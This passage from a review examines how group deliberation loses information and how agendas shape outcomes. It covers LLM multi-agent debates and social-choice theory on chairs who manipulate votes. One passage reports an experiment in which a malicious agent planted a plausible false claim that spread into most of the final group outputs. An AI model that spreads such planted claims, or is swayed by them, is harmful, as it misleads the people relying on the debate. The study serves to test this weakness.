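The subtypes of premature consensus overlap, so their counts add up to more than the total. Pitre and colleagues also counted, as a separate category, 1,067 debates in which the group kept an earlier wrong answer or interpretation after it had a chance to correct it.

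To check the automatic labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels matched the final human labels fairly well, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and spurious labels. This agreement doesn't show that premature consensus caused the failures, because both sets of labels came from looking for problems in debates that had ended badly.

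Pitre and colleagues therefore also had a model label 500 successful debates without giving it the outcomes. It labeled 20 percent of them as showing premature consensus, compared with 71 percent of failed debates on the same kinds of task. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the procedure used to label the failed debates assumed that they had failed.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. It used 152 pairs of debates. The two debates in each pair were on the same question, but one ended in a right answer and the other in a wrong one. A model that was not shown the outcomes labelled 134 of the 304 debates as premature consensus, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. Much of the difference between 20 and 71 percent may therefore come from the labelling and from differences between questions. The labels were also uncertain, as two labelling runs agreed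 on only 81 percent of the debates. Agents often agree too quickly, but these results give little reason to think they do so mainly when they are wrong.

None of these counts measures the influence of a first speaker, because the agents answered independently in the first round. An "early answer" could be one that most of them had chosen before they communicated. When a debate ended after that round because the agents already agreed, their answer was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for longer debates. Anchoring cannot explain the early agreement, which probably occurred because the questions were easier.

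First-round answers predicted final ones. On six of the task sets, a majority that was right in the first round was still right at the end in about 91 percent of cases, and a wrong majority was still wrong in about 66 percent. But agents that ignored each other and repeated their first answers would produce a similar pattern. GPT-4o repeated its answer in most cases when Hao and colleagues asked it to reconsider alone.

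A direct test would have agents speak in turn on the same question, with a different agent going first each time. If they behaved like the members in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, the group's answer would follow whoever went first, and the second speaker would have about half as much influence as the first.

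## Arguments that are raised and then dropped

A group does not always examine the arguments its members raise. Once one of the four members has stated B2, everyone has heard it, but it will affect the decision only if they remember it and weigh it when they choose.

### Repetition after the first mention

*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, a study of teams of executives, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that group members mention shared information more often than unshared information, and also repeat it more often once someone has mentioned it. The review cites a 1989 study by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna and the 1996 study of medical teams by Larson and colleagues. Groups' written summaries of their discussions also favour shared information, so anyone who relies on a summary gets an even narrower selection.

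The sampling model explains why unshared facts are less likely to come up in the first place, but it doesn't explain this second bias. Once the first member has mentioned B1, all four have heard it and any of them could repeat it. If they chose at random from everything they had heard, B1 would come up again as often as A1.

Memory may account for part of the difference. Members who knew A1 before the meeting encounter it again when somebody mentions it, but most of them are hearing B1 for the first time. The group's response may matter too. The National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, explains that a member may not repeat an unfamiliar fact that gets a cool response. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman found in *Mutual Enhancement* that partners' favourable ratings of each other were related to exchanging the same information, but not to how much they liked each other.

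Unshared facts also tend to come up late, which leaves less time to return to them. *Information sharing in decision-making groups* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys, 1994) found that groups without training in decision-making discussed shared information before unshared information.

Leaders can partly counteract groups' bias toward repeating shared information. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996) found that leaders of medical teams repeated more case information than other members did, and repeated unshared information at a steadily increasing rate. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that people the group already considers capable don't need to prove themselves by repeating what everyone knows, so they are freer to discuss unfamiliar facts. These leaders behaved quite differently from the directive leaders in the groupthink experiments.

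However, how often a group repeats a fact is only a rough measure of how well it examines that fact. A group may consider a fact carefully after one mention, or repeat it ten times without asking what follows from it. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that coverage matters more than focus, which suggests that a first mention helps, even if it doesn't ensure that the group uses the fact in its decision.

### What listeners forget

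Talking about some facts can make people forget others, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Suppose a committee member reads several facts about each of two job candidates, then recalls only one, about the first candidate's teaching. She will probably remember that fact better later, but she may remember the other facts about the first candidate worse than those about the second, whom she hasn't thought about since. Ordinary forgetting would affect both sets of unmentioned facts equally.

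In *Silence Is Not Golden* (2007), the psychologists Alexandru Cuc, Jonathan Koppel and William Hirst tested whether this also happens to people who only listen. Two people studied the same material, then one recalled part of it while the other listened. The material was word pairs in the first experiment and stories in the second. In the third, the participants talked freely instead of following a controlled procedure.

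Like speakers, listeners had more trouble remembering unmentioned material when it was related to what had been said than when it was unrelated. One explanation is that listeners silently recall the mentioned material along with the speaker.

In a deliberation, hearing others go over A1 could therefore make a member forget a related argument that she had meant to raise or that somebody had mentioned earlier. These experiments measured memory, though, and did not test whether such forgetting changes decisions. It should also matter less to members who have notes in front of them.

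Coman and colleagues extended this research to networks in *Mnemonic Convergence in Social Networks* (2016). They formed 14 communities of ten people, who studied the same material and then discussed it by computer in pairs chosen by the researchers. Afterwards, members' memories overlapped more than before, especially in communities without separate clusters. Coman and colleagues traced this convergence to two effects of discussion: it strengthened the memories people discussed and suppressed related ones they did not. A whole community can therefore come to forget the same facts, even though its members only talk in pairs.

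### Tracking facts through a debate

Language-model agents don't forget what is in their prompts, but the program running a debate may not keep every fact in those prompts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting factual attrition, in which facts that members held at the start are lost over rounds of discussion. Their method, DELIBTRACE, follows individual facts through a debate.

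They used 710 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,044 news stories. Each came with a yes-or-no question on which people could reasonably disagree. The procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, splits the background into atomic facts, which are short statements that someone could check separately. After merging similar ones, it keeps about 12 facts per dilemma and 16 per news story.
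2. It labels some facts as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone understands or answers the question. About eight facts per issue are critical.
3. It sorts the facts into four sets, which may overlap. Each agent receives one set and a position, yes or no, and writes a post that should mention all its facts.
4. In each of three rounds, an agent reads its own previous post and other agents' posts, then writes a new paragraph. The instructions ask it to keep the facts it knows as far as possible, but the prompt no longer contains the list of facts.
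5. After each round, GPT-5 records which facts each post expresses.

Wan and colleagues compared three communication structures. Agents read everyone's posts in the fully connected structure, only their neighbours' posts in the chain, and the posts of the agents directly above and below them in the tree.

They measured retention in two ways. Group retention is the share of the original facts that appear in at least one agent's post. Agent retention compares each post with the facts its author started with:

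agent retention = facts in both the original set and the post / facts in either one

One dilemma came from a woman whose boyfriend had not renewed his passport before a holiday abroad. She had reminded him several times and now planned to say nothing and travel without him. One agent started with six facts and argued that she was wrong. In its first post, it mentioned that the passport had expired in May 2018. By the third round, it referred to "numerous reminders" but no longer mentioned a passport. Its third-round post included two of its original facts and one it had picked up from the others. The original set and the post together contained seven different facts, two of which appeared in both, so the agent's retention was 2/7, or 29 percent.

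If the agent had not picked up the extra fact, its retention would have been 2/6, or 33 percent. So the measure penalizes agents for learning from each other, which is one purpose of discussion. Group retention doesn't have this problem, so it better measures what a debate loses.

### Losses by model and structure

Before the debate, the agents' posts together contained almost every critical fact. The table shows how many of these facts were still in at least one post after three rounds.

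| Model | Structure | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Fully connected | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tree | 35% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Chain | 36% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fully connected | 77% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Tree | 77% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Chain | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Fully connected | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Tree | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Chain | 78% | 71% |

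The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 72 percent of critical facts during discussion, comes from GPT-4.1 discussing news in the sparser structures. The two newer models lost 22 to 38 percent. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the structure, which made a clear difference only for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 may write more concisely. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. But length can't fully explain the differences in how many facts the models lost, because Gemini wrote the longest descriptions and still lost more facts than Qwen in the news debates.

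Agents could also lose facts just by rewriting a post several times. To measure this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts alone. On the news stories, these agents lost 19 percent of the critical facts in three rounds, compared with 68 percent in a fully connected debate. Most of the loss in the debate therefore depended on reading other agents' posts. Agents may have dropped facts as they moved towards each other's positions, or because they had to respond to several posts in a single paragraph, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

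A good summary has to leave out some facts, and the agents dropped critical facts less often than other facts. In fully connected debates about the dilemmas, GPT-4.1 agents kept 47 percent of the critical facts but only 33 percent of all facts. Given the average number of each, this implies that they kept fewer than a tenth of the facts that GPT-5 had labelled as not critical.

### Whether the missing facts mattered

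Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the facts that remained would give a reader a significantly wrong idea of the original event. After one round, it judged that the remaining facts were misleading in at least one post for 31 percent of the dilemmas and 34 percent of the news stories. After three rounds, the figures were 65 and 58 percent. This is the best evidence that losing facts does damage, although it relies on one model's judgement.

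The figure was around 90 percent or higher for facts that appeared in every agent's post. This result is less informative because the agents started with different facts, so few could appear in every post, and because the figure hardly changed between the first round and the third.

Another test used dilemmas on which almost all human judges agreed and which a single model answered correctly when it had all the facts. After a debate, the agents' majority answer was wrong in 19 percent of these cases. Wan and colleagues attribute the errors to lost facts, but the errors could also have arisen because each agent started with only some of the facts and had to defend an assigned position, which may have been wrong. And because the test included only cases that the single model got right, the debates could not do better than it had.

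The agents' final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model and structure. Wan and colleagues conclude that debate pulls agents back towards the model's prior opinion. But the model had read the full background before it answered directly, so some of the agreement may reflect the evidence rather than a prior opinion.

They also added a malicious agent to debates about news. GPT-5 wrote the agent a plausible false claim, which GPT-4.1 could always identify as false when given the full article. The claim still appeared in 59 percent of the final group outputs, and the other agents' posts kept only 19 percent of the critical facts. Without the malicious agent, posts in the news debates kept 32 percent. The paper instead compares the 19 percent with 47 percent, which is the figure for debates about moral dilemmas,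 so the additional loss was about half as large as the paper suggests.

### Stubborn agents and mixed models

Preserving disagreement among agents isn't enough to preserve the evidence behind it. Wan and colleagues told some agents to keep their original view unless they met overwhelming evidence. These agents continued to disagree with each other much more than agents with the ordinary instructions, but they kept hardly any more facts.

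A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60 percent of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 36 percent for a group of three OpenAI models. Most of this advantage probably comes from including two models that lose fewer facts, although Wan and colleagues infer that diversity slows the loss. When each model in the mixed group debated with copies of itself, the three kept 32, 65 and 72 percent, an average of 56 percent, which is only slightly below the mixed group's 60 percent.

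### Facts that agents considered but did not restate

DELIBTRACE records what agents write, which may not be everything they considered. Suppose each of the four members hears all the arguments for B, adds them up and switches to B. If they then announce only "I favour B", their retention is zero, even though they considered every argument and reached the right answer. Similarly, the agents in the passport debate may have left out the passport because they all knew what the discussion was about.

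This objection is weaker in later rounds. The agents' prompts contained only posts, so an agent could no longer consult a fact once it had disappeared from every post that agent could read. The fact might still have influenced positions that agents had already taken, but they could not use it to answer a new argument. Wan and colleagues regard the losses as a fundamental limitation of language models, because the agents lost facts they had been told to keep. But the program also made the losses permanent by withholding the original list, and a designer could easily change that.

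To test whether agents used a fact that nobody restated, a researcher could run the same debate with and without it. If the final positions differed, the fact had mattered. This would also help identify critical facts, which people find hard to agree on. Wan and colleagues gave three annotators pairs of facts and asked which fact in each pair was critical. Their choices matched GPT-5's labels 77 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Agreement among the annotators was 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

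The labels are therefore a rough guide to which facts matter. That makes the loss of critical facts harder to interpret, but the finding that agents lose facts still holds, because retention of all facts fell even further. Losing facts also doesn't always make an answer wrong, as the medical and disaster cases in *Right Answers, Wrong States* showed.

### A limit on closed discussions

A theorem from May 2026 sets a limit on what a group can recover once its messages have lost information. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, considers agents who receive evidence once and afterwards work only from each other's messages. Let E be the evidence and Oₜ all the agents' messages in round t. The mutual information I(E; Oₜ) measures how much reading those messages reduces uncertainty about the evidence. The theorem states that it cannot increase from one round to the next:

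I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ)

Suppose the evidence consists of two independent medical tests, each equally likely to be positive or negative. There are four equally likely combinations, so learning both results provides two bits of information. If agents report both results in the first round, their messages contain both bits. If they say in the next round only that the results differed, those messages rule out two of the four combinations and contain one bit. Agents who read only the second-round messages can only guess which test was positive, and guessing adds no information about the tests.

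This is an application of a standard result called the data processing inequality. When the new messages depend on the evidence only through the old ones:

I(E; Oₜ₊₁) = I(E; Oₜ) − I(E; Oₜ | Oₜ₊₁)

The last term is how much someone who had read the new messages could still learn about the evidence from the old ones. It is never negative, so the total cannot rise.

Shin lists four conditions: the agents share one model, they receive the evidence only at the start, each round depends only on the previous one, and the procedure treats all agents' messages alike. The second and third conditions matter most. As Shin acknowledges, a group of different models could not recover lost evidence either without further access to the source.

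DELIBTRACE comes close to meeting these two conditions, but many discussions do not. In Estornell and Liu's version of debate, agents see the question again in every round, including any evidence it contains. In a hidden-profile task, agents may keep their private facts in their prompts throughout. If an agent first mentions B4 in the third round, the messages then contain more information than before. People also remember things they have not yet said, and they can look things up.

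Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the group's messages taken together. Each of the four members starts with four of the seven arguments. If they voice everything they know in the first round, their messages contain all seven, and the total cannot rise. But each member can still learn three arguments from the others, so the theorem doesn't rule out the main benefit of deliberation.

It also does not limit how well agents reason about the evidence they have. The agents counting gems in the treasure chest had all the numbers from the start, and debate corrected one agent's arithmetic without adding information about the chest.

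The theorem also sets only a maximum, so it doesn't predict that agents will lose anything. If every message repeated all the evidence, the two sides of the inequality would be equal. A summary that changes only the wording can preserve every fact, so Shin goes too far in claiming that information must fall whenever the procedure can turn different sets of messages into the same result, as voting and summarizing do.

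In the experiments, Shin split each response into separate claims and scored how well the evidence supported them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shin acknowledges that this score doesn't estimate mutual information, the quantity in the theorem. A response that repeats all the evidence and adds an equal number of unsupported claims would score about half as much as one that only repeats the evidence, although it leaves out none of the evidence.

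The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 300 scientific claims.

| Procedure | Correct answers | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering alone | 59% | 0.349 |
| A form of debate called DebateCV | 52% | 0.200 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 54% | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without returning to the evidence | 35% | 0.308 |
| Questioning that returns to the evidence | 48% | 0.343 |

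Majority voting's score of almost zero is weak evidence about the agents' reasoning, because the final output was just a verdict with no claims to check. The last two rows are a better test of whether access to the evidence matters. Questioning that returned to the evidence produced slightly better-supported claims and considerably more correct answers. But this method also checked each answer without showing the model the original claim or its earlier reasoning, so renewed access to the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

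## How the agenda shapes a group's choice

A group's decision can be path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order in which the group votes, even if the group has heard and remembers every argument.

Suppose three council members have the cyclical preferences from the discussion of anchoring. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. The council votes on two of the options, then votes between the winner and the remaining option.

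| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, by 2 to 1 | A against C | C, by 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B, by 2 to 1 | B against A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| C against A | C, by 2 to 1 | C against B | B, by 2 to 1 |

The option that enters last always wins, because each option can beat only one of the others and the winner of the first vote has already beaten that one. A chair who wants C to win only has to schedule it last.

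The option put to the vote last has an advantage because it has to survive only one vote. Unlike the first speaker's advantage, this one doesn't depend on changing anyone's opinion. A chair who wanted C to win could use both effects by speaking for C first and putting it to the vote last.

### McKelvey's theorem

Cycles like this are fairly rare with three voters and three options. If each voter picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations would form a cycle, or 5.6 percent. Cycles become much harder to avoid when a group can choose from many policies that differ in several ways.

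In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a chair can lead a group from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes, unless there is a policy that no other can beat. In his model, policies are like points on a map, where one direction might stand for spending on schools and the other for spending on roads. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. With two or more dimensions, an unbeatable policy exists only if the voters' favourite points balance one another in an unusual way.

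The theorem also assumes that the chair controls the proposals and knows what the voters want, and that the voters compare only the two policies in front of them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) stresses this last assumption, because experienced legislators usually think about what will come next.

Dividing money produces cycles for much the same reason. Suppose Leo, Nina and a chair must divide $90,000, and each cares only about their own share. They start with an equal division, and the chair makes three proposals. The table gives the shares in thousands of dollars, in the order chair, Leo, Nina.

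| Current division | Chair's proposal | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 45, 45, 0 | The chair and Leo |
| 45, 45, 0 | 60, 0, 30 | The chair and Nina |
| 60, 0, 30 | 89, 1, 0 | The chair and Leo |

A majority gains at every step, yet Leo and Nina end up with $1,000 between them. They would vote to go back to the equal division, but the chair doesn't offer that vote.

### The flying club

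In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Charles Plott and Michael Levine (1978) describe a chance to apply this kind of theory to a real group. They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide on the size and composition of its fleet. Earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club planned to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the aircraft and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

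An earlier version of this work, Levine and Plott's *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), presents a mathematical theory in which the way an agenda groups the alternatives systematically influences what the group chooses. It offers the application to a real decision and several series of experiments as support. The experiments matter because a club might have chosen the same fleet under another agenda, so a single vote is weak evidence. Levine and Plott concluded that controlling only the agenda appears to be enough to control a decision "within a range of circumstances", and that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

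Grouping can matter even without a cycle. Suppose a club with five members is choosing a fleet. Two members rank the options, from best to worst, as small aircraft, mixed, large aircraft. Two have the opposite ranking, and one ranks them mixed, small, large. The mixed fleet would beat either of the others by three votes to two.

Now suppose the chair first asks whether all the aircraft should be the same size. If members vote for the answer that keeps their favourite fleet available, four say yes. An all-small fleet then beats an all-large one by three votes to two, although three of the five members would have preferred a mixed fleet to the all-small one. If the chair had first asked whether to rule out an all-large fleet, three members would have said yes, and the mixed fleet would then have beaten the all-small one.

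The question about size eliminates the compromise before anyone has compared the fleets, even though it sounds like a neutral way to start. Afterwards, nobody has a reason to argue for the compromise. Groups often narrow their options informally as well. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), also by Levine and Plott, mentions committee reports, common consent and decisions by the chairman as examples.

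### Members who look ahead

The two members who want large aircraft could have prevented this result. If they had foreseen that small aircraft would win the second vote, they would have voted for a mixed fleet in the first. Strategic voting can therefore limit a chair's power.

It also limits the chair who is dividing the $90,000, if she must announce all three proposals in advance. Assume that members support a proposal only if it will leave them better off in the end. At the second vote, Nina can see that accepting $30,000 will only lead to the third proposal, which gives her nothing. She also gets nothing under the current division, so she has no reason to vote for the second proposal. Leo opposes it, so it would fail. The third proposal would then fail too, and the group would stop at 45, 45, 0.

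Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved a general limit of this kind in 1984. If voters look ahead and the agenda is fixed, a chair can obtain only policies that the starting policy does not "cover". Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that would beat A would also beat B. When there are many possible policies, this often rules out most of what a chair might want.

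Ali and colleagues asked what happens if the chair can instead choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. This makes her more flexible, but she can no longer commit herself to a future proposal, and the voters know it. In the example, she now needs only two votes:

1. If the equal division still stood at the last vote, the chair would propose 59, 31, 0. She and Leo would pass it.
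2. She therefore proposes 59, 31, 0 one vote earlier. Nina supports it, although it gives her nothing, because she can see what the chair will do next.
3. Once Leo has 31 and Nina has nothing, Nina's vote is the cheaper one to win. The chair proposes 89, 0, 1, and Nina accepts.

Nina looks ahead correctly at every step and ends up with $1,000. Rejecting the first proposal would have left her with nothing.

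Ali and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, a chair with this power gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy, if and only if the choice is "manipulable". A choice is manipulable if, for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Dividing money meets this condition. So do almost all choices among policies that vary along three or more dimensions, if voters prefer policies closer to their own favourites. A chair may therefore benefit from combining a simple issue with others, or from adding payments to it.

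The rules of a group can still restrain its chair. Some assemblies end with a vote between the surviving proposal and the original policy. If Leo and Nina could count on a final vote between the surviving proposal and the equal division, they would reject 89, 0, 1, and the chair could get no more than 59. The chair's power also depends on deadlines. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which a group can reconsider its decision indefinitely and the chair has much less power. Their own result depends on everyone knowing when the last vote will be.

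### Trading votes for early proposals

A late position is useful when options compete for a single place, but an early one may be better when a committee can accept any number of separate proposals. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) tested this in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* with 225 participants in committees of three. Each committee voted on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two.

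If all three proposals passed, everyone would gain two points. But selfish members who looked ahead would pass none of them. Two members would lose from the last proposal and have no reason to support it, so nobody could expect a favour in return for supporting an earlier one.

The computer set the order at random in some committees, and a chair chose it in others. Members saw either how everyone had voted or only whether the proposal had passed. The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that lost them points.

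| Who set the order, and what members saw | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, results only | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair, results only | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Computer, individual votes | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair, individual votes | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Members supported each other's early proposals hoping for support in return, and this hope was strongest when others could see who had supported a proposal. By the third vote, members had nothing left to trade. Most chairs took advantage of this, putting their own proposal first in 61 percent of cases and last in only 8 percent. They put it first more often as they gained experience.

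The other members did not punish chairs enough to stop them. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members did when votes were secret. After their own proposal had come first and passed, chairs supported the third proposal 48 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for other members in the same position.

Participants could not communicate and knew exactly what each proposal was worth to everyone, so the advantage of early proposals cannot have come from persuasion or from anchoring on an early opinion. In a real committee, where people also persuade each other and anchor on early opinions, it would be hard to tell why early proposals did well.

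### Earlier decisions that bind later ones

Groups decide on reasons as well as options, and these decisions may be logically connected. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), the philosopher and political scientist Christian List studies groups that decide on connected propositions one at a time.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a contract was valid (p) and whether the defendant broke it (q). They agree that she owes damages only if both are true, so the verdict depends on "p and q".

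| Judge | Was the contract valid? (p) | Did she break it? (q) | Does she owe damages? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the three majority views cannot all be true. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

List's model resolves such conflicts by giving priority to the group's earlier decisions. The group takes up the propositions in a set order. If its earlier decisions logically settle the next proposition, it accepts what they imply. Otherwise, it follows the majority.

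| Question that comes last | What the judges decide by majority | What logic then forces on them |
|---|---|---|
| Does she owe damages? | The contract was valid, and she broke it | She owes damages |
| Did she break the contract? | The contract was valid, and she owes nothing | She did not break it |
| Was the contract valid? | She broke the contract, and she owes nothing | It was not valid |

The judges can take the three questions in six orders, but the result depends only on which question comes last. The majority gets its way on every question except that one, whereas in the council's votes coming last helped an option to win. *Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt, 2021) uses the same pattern of judgements to illustrate a sequential vote.

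In another of List's examples, which he adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three ministers each want to raise spending on two of three items: education, health care and defence. Each minister favours a different pair, so every item has a majority of two to one. All three ministers oppose a tax increase, but they agree that raising spending on all three items would require one.

If the ministers vote on taxes first, they unanimously reject an increase. They then approve more spending on education and health care, and have to reject more spending on defence, although a majority wants it. If they vote on the three spending increases first, they approve all of them and have to raise taxes, which every minister opposes.

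Honouring earlier decisions is often sensible. Courts follow precedent, governments lose credibility when they break commitments, and some decisions are expensive to undo. List notes that a group could instead keep its latest decision and revise an earlier one. A program that has AI agents vote on one sub-question at a time, and presents each result as settled in later prompts, would also give priority to earlier decisions.

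### When the order matters

List's first main result is that changing the order of the questions can switch a group from accepting a proposition to accepting its negation if and only if the initial views conflict over that proposition. For the court, the initial views are the majority's views on each question.

A milder form of path dependence can occur when a group's initial views are consistent but do not include everything that follows from them. Different orders of discussion can then lead to different results that do not contradict each other. Suppose a group accepts p and accepts q, but has no settled view on "p and q". If it considers p and q separately first, logic commits it to accepting "p and q", but if it starts with "p and q", it leaves that question open.

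An individual can avoid both forms by having consistent views and accepting what follows from them. List's second result is a proof that no method of combining a group's views can guarantee that order never matters if the method gives all members equal weight, allows them any consistent and complete set of views, and always settles every proposition. Order may still make no difference in a particular case. If the three judges agreed on everything, for example, every order would produce the same verdict.

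The third result is that the group's choice can be manipulated. A chair who sets the order can choose between contradictory outcomes. Agreeing on the order in advance prevents this, but members can still gain by misrepresenting their views. In the government's case, suppose the order is taxes, education, health care, defence, and the minister who wants more spending on health care and defence cares most about defence. If she votes honestly, health care passes and defence fails. If she votes against health care, it fails, and the government is then free to approve defence.

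Manipulating a long agenda may be difficult in practice. Baumeister and colleagues show that with many complex propositions, even predicting the result of a given order can be computationally hard. A chair would also need to know how everyone will vote. These obstacles do little to protect a group with three questions and members who have already made their opinions clear.

### Ways to avoid path dependence

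List considers giving up each of the conditions behind his second result. The group could stop requiring an answer to every question and accept only what its members unanimously accept. The order of the questions would then never matter, but any member could block a decision.

Requiring a large majority may be enough to prevent contradictory outcomes. If the agenda contains *m* distinct questions, more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the members must accept a proposition before the group does. With the court's three questions, that is more than two thirds, so a panel of 30 judges would need 21 votes. A panel of three would need to be unanimous, and the judges in the example would decide nothing. Even when a group reaches the threshold on some questions, the milder form of path dependence can remain.

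The group could also give up equality and let one consistent member decide everything. This would remove path dependence, but it would also remove most of the reason for having a group.

List finds it more promising that members' views may have some structure. Suppose the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. List calls this unidimensional alignment. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is on the majority side of every question. The majority's views are the same as that person's, so they are consistent and the order of the questions does not matter.

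The three judges cannot line up this way. The third judge alone rejects p, the second alone rejects q, and the first alone accepts "p and q", so each would have to stand at an end of the line, but there are only two ends for three judges.

### Choosing which propositions to consider

A chair may also control which questions the group considers. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise.

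| Board member | Will prices rise? | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The chair of a board wants it to conclude that prices will rise, but he knows that most members would vote against this. He takes the question off the agenda and instead asks whether there will be growth and whether growth would raise prices. Majorities say yes to both. Together these answers imply that prices will rise, although the board never voted on that conclusion and most of its members reject it.

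Dietrich examines three kinds of protection against this. Basic protection prevents a change of agenda from reversing a group's answer to a question it votes on directly. Full protection also covers conclusions that follow from the group's answers, so it would stop the central banker. A more limited kind covers only conclusions that every member accepts, whether or not the group votes on them.

Dietrich proves that when an agenda contains more than one real issue, full protection is possible only if one member dictates the group's answers or the answers ignore the members altogether. Basic protection leads to dictatorship for a narrower class of agendas, if the group must adopt any complete set of judgements that all its members share. If a group wants to meet that condition and have both basic protection and protection for unanimous conclusions, nearly every agenda requires a dictator.

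The main exception is an agenda whose questions form a scale, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1 percent, at most 2 percent, and so on. Anyone who says yes to one of these must say yes to all the higher ones. Majority voting works well here because the members can be ordered by their forecasts.

These proofs assume that adding or removing a question does not change what any individual thinks. Dietrich points out that if it did, the agenda setter would have more opportunities for manipulation, which his model leaves out.

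### Framing and the order of thoughts

One person can also reach different conclusions from the same starting views. List imagines someone who finds all of these claims plausible when he considers each alone:

- Young people should be free to decide what to do after school.
- If they should be free to decide, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime among young people.
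- If it reduces crime, it is justifiable.

If he starts with the two claims about freedom, he concludes that national service is not justifiable, and must later reject the claim that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with the claims about crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable, and must later give up one of the claims about freedom. He reasons validly both times. The fault lies in his initial views, which conflict in a way he has not noticed.

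*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses this idea to explain framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain programme, but when they were described as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble.

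On Gold and List's account, a framing effect requires that different descriptions lead people to consider the relevant claims in different orders, and that those orders lead to different decisions. Logic can establish only the second condition. Psychologists would have to test whether talk of "saving" brings different claims to mind from talk of "dying". They also have other explanations of framing effects, such as that people avoid risk when they expect gains and seek it when they expect losses. Gold and List regard their account as consistent with some of this research and do not claim to have ruled out the alternatives.

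Their model also allows a person to stop deliberating before considering every relevant claim. Someone who hears about freedom and immediately makes up his mind may never think about crime. A chair who opens a meeting with one consideration could have the same effect on several people at once, and the group might then decide before anyone raises the other consideration.

### Seeing an issue along one dimension

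The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that voting cycles make it hard to interpret a majority decision as the will of the people. John Dryzek and Christian List replied in 2003 that this overlooks how discussion may lead people to see an issue in terms of a single dimension, such as cost, even if they still disagree about how much to spend.

Majority preferences cannot cycle if the options can be arranged along a line, such as small, medium and large budgets, and each voter likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the number of voters is also odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option, whatever the order of the votes.

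In 2013, List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea with data from Fishkin's deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, before and after discussion. This share increased, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best.

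This last finding matters because rankings can also align when members copy the first speaker, as in Rafiee Rad and colleagues' simulations. Copying would have produced more agreement about the options themselves. The results therefore suggest that participants learned something about how the options relate to each other. But comparing rankings before and after the event cannot show whether they learned it from discussion or from the briefing materials.

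The distinction matters because someone has to choose the dimension. Suppose the three council members from the start of this section are considering sites A, B and C for a library. B is in the middle on cost, C on how soon the library could open, and A on distance from the town centre. Whichever dimension the council adopts, two members' rankings already fit it. The third member keeps the same favourite but moves the middle site from last place to second.

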